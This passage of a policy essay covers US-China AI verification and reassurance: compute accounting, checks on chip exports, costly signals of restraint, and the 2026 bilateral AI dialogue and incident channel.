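Still, this sensor resembles the one at the missile factory gate. It shows whether a chip is training a model while revealing little about the model, as a secure deal requires. It can't show what the model is for or detect training on chips that inspectors don't know about.

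Brundage suggests dealing with hidden computing by accounting for all other computing. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so a country that shows how it used nearly all its chips has little capacity left for secret work, though that may still be enough. One ChinaTalk analyst estimated that China has the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s. If China accounted for 95% of them, the remaining 5% would equal 135,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole Horinger site.

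Governments could practise verification on a smaller problem by checking where exported AI chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that these checks would test methods that a later AI treaty might need. Some of them intrude very little, such as comparing a buyer's declared use of its chips with its line of business. A video tour of a data centre, directed by an auditor, is more invasive.

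A full register of AI chips would also help anyone planning to attack them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to learn as much as it can about China's progress while hiding and dispersing parts of its own AI industry. Each measure makes sense for the country that takes it, but if both countries took them all, each would find it harder to monitor the other. Mazarr doubts in any case that intelligence about a rival's AI could be reliable enough to justify a war.

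### Showing intentions instead of capabilities

A government that can't or won't reveal what its AI can do might still try to show that it wouldn't use that AI to destroy a rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest explore how the United States could do this. Because statements alone are weak evidence, they look for signals that an aggressive state would have to give up a lot to send.

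Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't work here. Suppose the United States would lose 5 in a preventive war, and dominating China would be worth 10 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 5 to avoid the war. The aggressive government would pay up to 15, because avoiding the war would also preserve its chance to dominate China. The aggressive government would therefore match any amount the restrained one was willing to pay, so China would learn nothing from the spending.

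A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the aggressive government later faced a penalty greater than 10 for domination, it would no longer be worth pursuing. Other countries could hardly impose such a penalty on a state that already had a decisive advantage, so Patell and Guest consider placing something valuable under another country's control beforehand. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked.

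Such signals may fail for two reasons. First, the power shift itself could undermine them, because AI might make the United States so rich that a penalty that looks huge today would seem trivial later, or so strong that it could take the chips back by force. Second, a restrained president will eventually leave office, and even the same president might want different things after gaining overwhelming power.

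Political change may have the opposite effect on formal agreements. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible. The two claims are compatible, since rivals who don't know who will govern next may find inspections more useful than promises.

Doubt also makes reassurance easier. China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy China. If Chinese leaders think an attack has a 50% chance of working and carries a 10% risk of nuclear war, then under the earlier calculation they attack if they think the chance of domination is above about 18%.

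If they were sure of the first two points and 90% sure of the third, American signals would have to lower that 90% to 18%. If they gave each of the first two points only an even chance, the overall danger would start at about 22%. Lowering the 90% to 70% would then be enough, because the overall danger would fall to 17.5%, which is below 18%.

This puts reassurance in conflict with openness about capabilities. If the United States revealed test results that raised the first two chances to 80% each, the danger would return to about 45%, even though China's view of American intentions had not changed. Patell and Guest notice a similar problem with some of their own proposals. New rules to restrain the use of AI-designed weapons might lead rivals to expect such weapons soon.

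### What the United States and China have agreed to share

On 26 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that China and the United States would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The next exchange was due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the American text calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text calls it an "AI Dialogue", but that the wording is otherwise nearly the same. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

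These passages provide for an exchange of views but don't mention inspections, computing sites or unreleased models, so they do little to show either government how far ahead the other is. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account of the talks, which emphasises preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, a danger that both governments face.

The incident channel could help with the narrower problem of accidents being mistaken for attacks. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese power company's network by accident, Chinese officials might take it for sabotage. A quick explanation could stop them from retaliating, if they believed it. Brundage warns that hotlines may be too slow when automated systems on both sides react to each other within seconds, unless the two governments prepare for this in advance.
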